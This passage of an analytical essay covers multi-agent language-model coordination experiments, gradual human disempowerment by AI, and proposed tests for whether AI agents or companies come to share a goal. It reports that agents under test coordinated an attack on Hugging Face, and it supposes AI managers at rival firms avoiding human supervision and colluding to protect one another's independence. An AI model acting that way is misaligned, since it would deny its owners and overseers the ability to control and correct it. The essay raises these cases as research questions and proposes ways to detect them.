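The result may have less to do with intelligence than the title implies. Johnson's simplest agents don't predict anything. Each flips a coin that he weights to come up "use" with a probability equal to the capacity divided by seven. If there is room for two, each agent tries two times in seven. The capacity also affects the other agents, because external software uses it to convert a language model's forecast of demand into a probability of trying. But nothing sets that probability to match the capacity exactly. In the group-forming version, some agents go against the forecast, and even with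 plenty of room, only three or four of the seven try on average. The table compares the weighted coins with fair coins, which ignore the capacity and average 3.5 attempts.

| Room for | Overload with weighted coins | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Fair coins do worse than weighted ones when the resource has room for up to three agents, and better when it has room for four or more. Johnson found his crossover at about the same point, but the coins don't differ in intelligence, so a similar crossover can occur without such a difference. With room for one agent, his group-forming agents overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, close to the 94% for fair coins. Capability might still matter, since he cites separate work in which much larger models did even worse at the same game,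 but his main experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

Agents won a round if they stayed out of an overloaded resource, so they could win without getting anything from the crowding. This helps explain how some of the group-forming agents won 84% of rounds when the resource had room for only one agent and was nearly always overloaded.

The agents formed groups because Johnson had programmed them to, and no group aimed to cause an overload. When there was room for two agents, grouping even reduced overloads by about 12 percentage points. An operator could change the outcome without having to change the agents' goals, either by adding capacity or by telling each device how often to try.

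### Measuring whether a group is more than its parts

None of the studies described so far measured whether the agents had become a group in any interesting sense. Riedl (2025) tried to measure this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, using 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guessed a number, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

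Agents can reach a shared target more easily if they respond differently to the same feedback. Suppose the target is 275 and ten agents each guess 25, for a total of 250. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total jumps to 300. They then all subtract 5, and the total returns to 250. If only five of them add 5 to their first guess, they hit the target.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several agents provide together but none provides alone. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a light comes on only if the coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help an observer predict whether the light is on, but an observer who sees both knows. Riedl measured how much better the agents' current guesses predict the group's next error when taken together than when taken separately. He compared the results with shuffled data, in which any coordination would be accidental.

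In a third of the groups, the agents received only the rules of the game. In another third, each agent also had an invented personality. In the rest, each agent had a personality and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Groups of all three kinds showed some synergy on average, though the evidence for individual groups was weak. On one test, the combined result was highly significant, but only about 3.5% of groups individually passed the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. When Riedl took the agents three at a time, their guesses reliably predicted the group's next error only in the groups told to think about others. He describes this instruction as turning a collection of individuals into a stable group with a shared direction. The review *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the study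 as an example of how to check claims that a group of AI agents is more than the sum of its parts.

Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of group, so the better-coordinated groups weren't clearly better at the task. The agents also shared an aim from the start, because the rules gave them all the task of reaching the target. The measure therefore describes how they coordinated but can't show whether they had a collective goal. Testing the predictions of Jørgensen and colleagues' one-agent model would require changing the game, whereas Riedl's measure can be calculated from a record of the guesses alone.

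A researcher could add a countermeasure by fixing one agent's guess at zero halfway through. The others would then be told "too low" and raise their guesses even if each ignored the rest, so recovery alone wouldn't be evidence of a collective. Seeing whether they split the missing amount without overshooting would be more informative.

### The missing comparison

So far, these populations look more like equilibria that people can redirect than like collectives that defend an outcome. Fines reduced market division, a marketplace rule lowered prices, and committed agents overturned conventions. Written instructions, such as the ban on collusion and the request for truthful advertising, had much less effect when the payoffs rewarded the opposite behavior.

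This is weak evidence about collectives, however, because the agents had little opportunity to form one. In the experiments that tested a countermeasure, they communicated only through their moves and had no shared outcome to protect. Larger groups can do more outside such games. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, but there was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether a shared goal made them harder to stop.

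The experimenters also controlled every agent's rules. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish that situation from one in which several organisations share a set of rules and from open networks that nobody governs. On an open network, there may be nobody to impose a fine that works in the laboratory.

Neither side of the argument about collective goals will have much support until someone tests the same countermeasure on matched groups of agents that differ only in whether they share a representation of the outcome. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) recommend a suitable method in *Agentic Microphysics*. They build a harmful pattern out of simple rules and then vary one feature at a time. They applied this method to agents reading a news feed, where they could change the number of likes and the order of the stories separately.

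The market with two products could be adapted for five sellers. In one set of groups, each seller would try to maximise its own profit. In a second set, the sellers would have the same payoffs but also share a document that stated a high price as the group's aim and let them plan how to maintain it. A third set would share a document without a stated aim, because being able to exchange messages might matter more than having a shared goal. The researchers would compare only groups that had reached similar prices before the countermeasure, so that differences in starting prices didn't explain the results.

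The first countermeasure could be a fine larger than any seller's gain from the high price. If the argument for collective goals is right, sellers in the first set should lower their prices, while some groups in the second should keep them high at a loss or find a way to avoid the fine. The second countermeasure could be the ordered list of offenders, with sellers able to transfer money so that a group could repay whichever member was fined. Changing the aim in the document halfway through the experiment would show whether that aim was guiding any of the sellers.

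This experiment wouldn't have to be huge. If high prices returned in 10% of the groups without a shared aim and 30% of those with one, about 60 groups of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 groups for each set of rules. Finding no difference would also be informative, provided that the document had changed the sellers' behaviour before the countermeasure. Goals that agents develop on their own would be harder to study, because researchers would have to find groups with such goals before they could match them with others.

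## When people lose the means of changing the rules

A toll on the bridge, a fine for hasty developers and a ban on CFCs all need somebody who can impose them and has a reason to. Policy can redirect an equilibrium only if such people exist. In Critch's third Production Web story, governments become too weak to close the automated companies, but the story explains little about how this happens. If competition among AI companies also weakens voters, workers and governments, an equilibrium that nobody defends could become as hard to change as a collective's goal.

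Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how this could happen as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture.

### Why institutions serve people

Economies and governments often do roughly what people want, partly because people vote, boycott companies and go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues think the more important reason, though less visible, is that institutions need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, as in Alexander's example of the coffee plantation. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%.

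Governments also need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights, since a state that relies on skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to invest in them. Culture has a similar limit, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out.

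Oil-rich countries offer a partial test. A rentier state gets most of its money from sources such as oil, so it depends less on taxing its citizens' work. Its government can act more independently of them and use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a tax on AI, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Their citizens have little say in government but receive generous public services, so people can lack influence and still live comfortably.

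Norway has earned a lot from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still taxes wages heavily. Institutions that grew up while a government needed its people may therefore survive when it needs them less. Nobody knows how long those institutions would last if the government didn't need its people at all.

### Losing several kinds of leverage at once

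AI could remove the need for people without anyone intending to weaken them. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind companies that don't. Copying an AI system is also much faster than training a person, which takes years. If students think AI will soon do a certain job, fewer of them train for it, which gives employers more reason to use AI.

| What people can do | Why it works now | How AI could weaken it |
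|---|---|---|
| Strike | Employers need their work | AI can do the work |
| Spend money or boycott | Companies need customers | People earn a smaller share of income |
| Vote | Governments need taxes and cooperation | Revenue comes from AI, and officials rely on AI to write and apply laws |
| Protest or refuse orders | Governments need human police and soldiers | AI does more of the surveillance and fighting |

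One kind of influence might make up for the loss of another. People who lost their wages could vote for a government that taxed AI companies and shared out the money. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons this might not work. The first is that companies can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and if they succeed, they have more money to spend on the next campaign.

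The other reason is that the remedy can move the problem somewhere else. If the government supports everybody with taxes on AI, people can buy food, but they lose some of their influence over the government because they now depend on it for income and it no longer depends on their work.

Kulveit and colleagues describe an outcome that resists correction even though nobody needs to plan it and each participant looks after only its own interests. A company lobbies to protect its profits, a ministry automates an office to save money, and somebody chooses an AI companion because it is patient. In the faster Production Web story, by contrast, automated companies subsidise one another's projects to keep the public on their side.

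However, people can lose influence temporarily. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of recovering it. Depending on AI isn't enough to meet this definition, because people routinely delegate decisions and can still change the instructions. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene now, so they need to explain why later attempts would fail.

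### Would the owners lose power too?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. Wages may disappear, but somebody will own the AI systems and the companies that use them. If AI systems can't own property, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, they are so easy to copy that competition could push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that.

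The likely result is then a small group of very powerful humans, which the notes describe as dangerous in itself. The notes include a guess that, if people solve AI alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a rough personal estimate, not based on a calculation.

Some *Gradual Disempowerment* co-authors replied in the comments that owning something on paper may bring little control over it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend it. Property is also only as secure as the state that protects it. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn a living, but in an economy without jobs, a person who lived entirely on investments and lost them would have nothing to fall back on.

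Ownership may not keep its value in a changing economy either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocracy is a better example of a gradual loss of influence than the monarchy. As another commenter pointed out, English kings lost much of their power through violence and the threat of it, including the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II, which looks more like a takeover.

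A related disagreement is about whom the AI systems would serve. The co-authors expect a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, and they think the people nominally in charge of large organisations are often more like servants than masters. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that those people could see what was happening and change the AI's goals. This seems plausible for a company with one dominant owner, but changing the AI's goals is harder in a government whose constitution deliberately stops any one person from taking control.

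Much also depends on whether keeping humans in charge sets a group back once or slows its growth every year. Suppose two groups each control half of an economy, and only the second keeps humans in charge. If the second group loses a tenth of its resources once and then grows as fast as the first, it ends up with 47% of the economy. If its size relative to the first group instead shrinks by 5% every year, it has about 7% of the economy after fifty years.

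Like Christiano, the notes suggest that safety could reduce performance only slightly if the AI is aligned. One co-author expects large trade-offs between safety and performance because the technical methods won't be good enough. Nobody has measured the loss in performance for the kind of AI the notes discuss.

Rule by a few owners could make an equilibrium nearly as hard to redirect as the loss of all human influence would. The people still able to change the rules would be those who gained most from keeping them. They would have a strong reason to prevent extinction, but much less reason to give anyone else a say.

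In a reply to Kulveit on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett suggested that gradual and peaceful human disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that people don't generally think the decline of the aristocracy was bad. But the aristocrats' descendants can vote in the society that replaced theirs, while permanently disempowered humans would have no comparable say. Even someone who welcomed an AI-run civilisation might want people to be able to reverse the change if it turned out badly.

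### Waiting for the problem to appear

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that most of the work can wait until the problem develops. That suggestion relies on a few governments and companies cooperating. They would deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach agreements. The notes add that AI might not stay half-aligned for long, because millions of AI systems could work on improving alignment.

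The co-authors reply that leaders already appoint bad advisers, so access to a good one may not help. They add that cooperation creates gains that the parties have to divide, and the parties may fail to agree even if every deal on offer would be better than none. Some leaders might knowingly accept wealth and power for a hundred years in return for letting their AI take over afterwards. Rivals, including those who cared about the distant future, would then need more power in the short term just to keep up.

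Opposition could come from ordinary people instead. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing only the feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects many people to notice what is happening and organise against it, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812. He thinks workers who lose their jobs to AI may be better at organising than the textile workers were, because many will be skilled professionals.

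American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use while studios still needed writers. The strike shows that people can resist automation early on, but it is weak evidence that they could still do so once employers no longer need them. Jedlička's criticism is therefore a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly from the start, but a weaker reason to expect resistance to work near the end.

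The early signs could also be misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse before AI can do every task. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) presents a formal model in which AI at first makes human labour more useful, which keeps human economic power fairly high. That power then falls faster and faster as AI becomes a substitute for people. If this is right, a government that waited for wages to fall could lose several good years for acting. Neither model shows that wages will follow this path, but waiting works only if clear warnings come early.

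### How a window could close

Changing course may also become harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes organisations that speed up their operations with AI and then need still more AI to keep pace. Eventually, essential services might be unable to run without it, and people might have lost the skills to take over. The paper compares this to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without causing immense harm. A country that removed AI from its army would also be vulnerable to countries that hadn't.

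As an invented example, suppose people start with 100 units of leverage and initially need 20 to change the rules. Each year, their leverage falls by 10% and the amount they need rises by 10%. They can change the rules only while they have at least as much leverage as they need.

| Year | Leverage people have | Leverage they need | Can they change the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | Yes |
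| 4 | 66 | 29 | Yes |
| 8 | 43.0 | 42.9 | Just |
| 12 | 28 | 63 | No |
| 20 | 12 | 135 | No |

People start with five times the leverage they need at that point, but after eight years they no longer have enough. If they notice the problem in year 4, when they have lost a third of their leverage, and take five years to agree on a response, they are a year too late. The situation has been an equilibrium throughout, although nobody has defended it.

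In this example, slowing the process helps more than starting from a stronger position. Doubling people's initial leverage would keep the window open for another three and a half years, while halving both yearly changes to 5% would add eight years. This matters for judging rules that limit the use of AI, which Kulveit and colleagues call mostly "stopgaps" because the more money a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and because countries without limits may become more powerful. But a stopgap that doubles the time available could be very valuable if people use that time to build something more lasting.

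The window closes because people's leverage keeps falling and the leverage they need keeps rising, both without limit. If voting rights and property kept people's leverage from ever falling below 50, and the leverage they needed levelled off at 40, they could change the rules at any time. Much of the disagreement between Kulveit and colleagues and their critics is about whether such a floor exists. Norway is mild evidence that it does, but only for a government that still needs its people for a great deal.

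*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a more elaborate simulation. In it, governments move from one visible crisis to the next, lose the experts who could have prevented later problems, and hand more decisions to AI. Human capacity falls to a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards, such as ways for people to contest decisions. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. As in the simpler example, it matters a great deal whether the decline would really continue that far.

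If people can change the rules only for a limited time, the order in which governments adopt policies matters too. *Position* recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense on this view, but the tax would also give governments an income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work, which is how rentier states come to neglect their citizens.

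*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a policy that might reduce this problem. The state would give everyone money from AI taxes and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new government decision every year. The government could still confiscate the investments, but taking property that people already hold would probably provoke more resistance than cutting next year's payments.

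### When the beneficiaries organise

A lasting equilibrium may also gain defenders. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI entrepreneurs, their employees, and the service and infrastructure firms whose income depends on the industry. Its members would share an interest in expanding the use of AI and could adopt an ideology that justified it. One such ideology is successionism, the belief that AI should replace humans as the dominant form of life. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* worries that people might deliberately build power-seeking AI systems and hand them control, even if they knew how to build safer ones.

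This could turn an equilibrium into a collective goal in stages. At first, each company automates because its rivals do. Later, the companies form an association that, like the one in the developers' game, opposes limits only while doing so is profitable. Finally, some members come to value an automated economy for its own sake, and they persuade or replace the others. The group would keep defending the outcome at a loss only at this last stage.

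AI systems could go through similar stages. Suppose AI managers at competing companies each find that human supervision slows down their work. Each might separately avoid supervision to get its own task done. If they then exchanged messages about the problem and began to protect one another's independence, they would have a collective goal that nobody had given them. Doing so would require them to put that goal above the interests of the companies that own them.

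Beneficiaries have more to defend once the process is well advanced, which is also when other people have the least leverage. A fine that would have changed the behaviour of separate companies in year 2 might face an organised campaign for repeal in year 10. However, the people who lose out can organise too. Jedlička expects a resistance movement to form alongside the loyalist bloc and try to move the equilibrium.

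Lobbying alone doesn't prove this conversion, since it may simply be profitable. A more informative test is how companies respond when somebody pays them to accept a rule. Suppose that a law requiring human approval for major decisions costs each company 3 a year, and the government offers each of them 4. Companies that care only about profit should accept. A group that wanted to keep humans out of those decisions would refuse, although every member would make more money by agreeing.

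A refusal wouldn't be conclusive, because the companies might want more money or doubt that the government would keep paying. The government could test these explanations by raising the offer and paying several years in advance. Investigators could also check whether the companies compensate members hurt by a rule or punish members that cooperate with regulators. Cartels do both for profit, so the strongest evidence would be companies continuing to do so after automation had stopped being profitable.

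An investigator could look for AI systems doing favours that cost their owners money. For example, an AI that buys supplies might prefer suppliers with no human managers, which could be sensible if they respond faster. The investigator could offer it an equally fast and reliable supplier that has human managers and charges less. If the AI still chose the supplier without human managers, and similar systems at rival companies did the same, they might be protecting a shared outcome. Or they might have learned the same bad habit in training, so the investigator would need to check whether their choices changed when they could no longer communicate.

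Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the shift through measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and AI's role in lobbying. These measures would help people judge how much leverage they have left, but wouldn't distinguish companies that automate to keep up with their rivals from a group that wants humans out of the way. Regulators would need to test for that difference separately, while they still had the power to act on the results.
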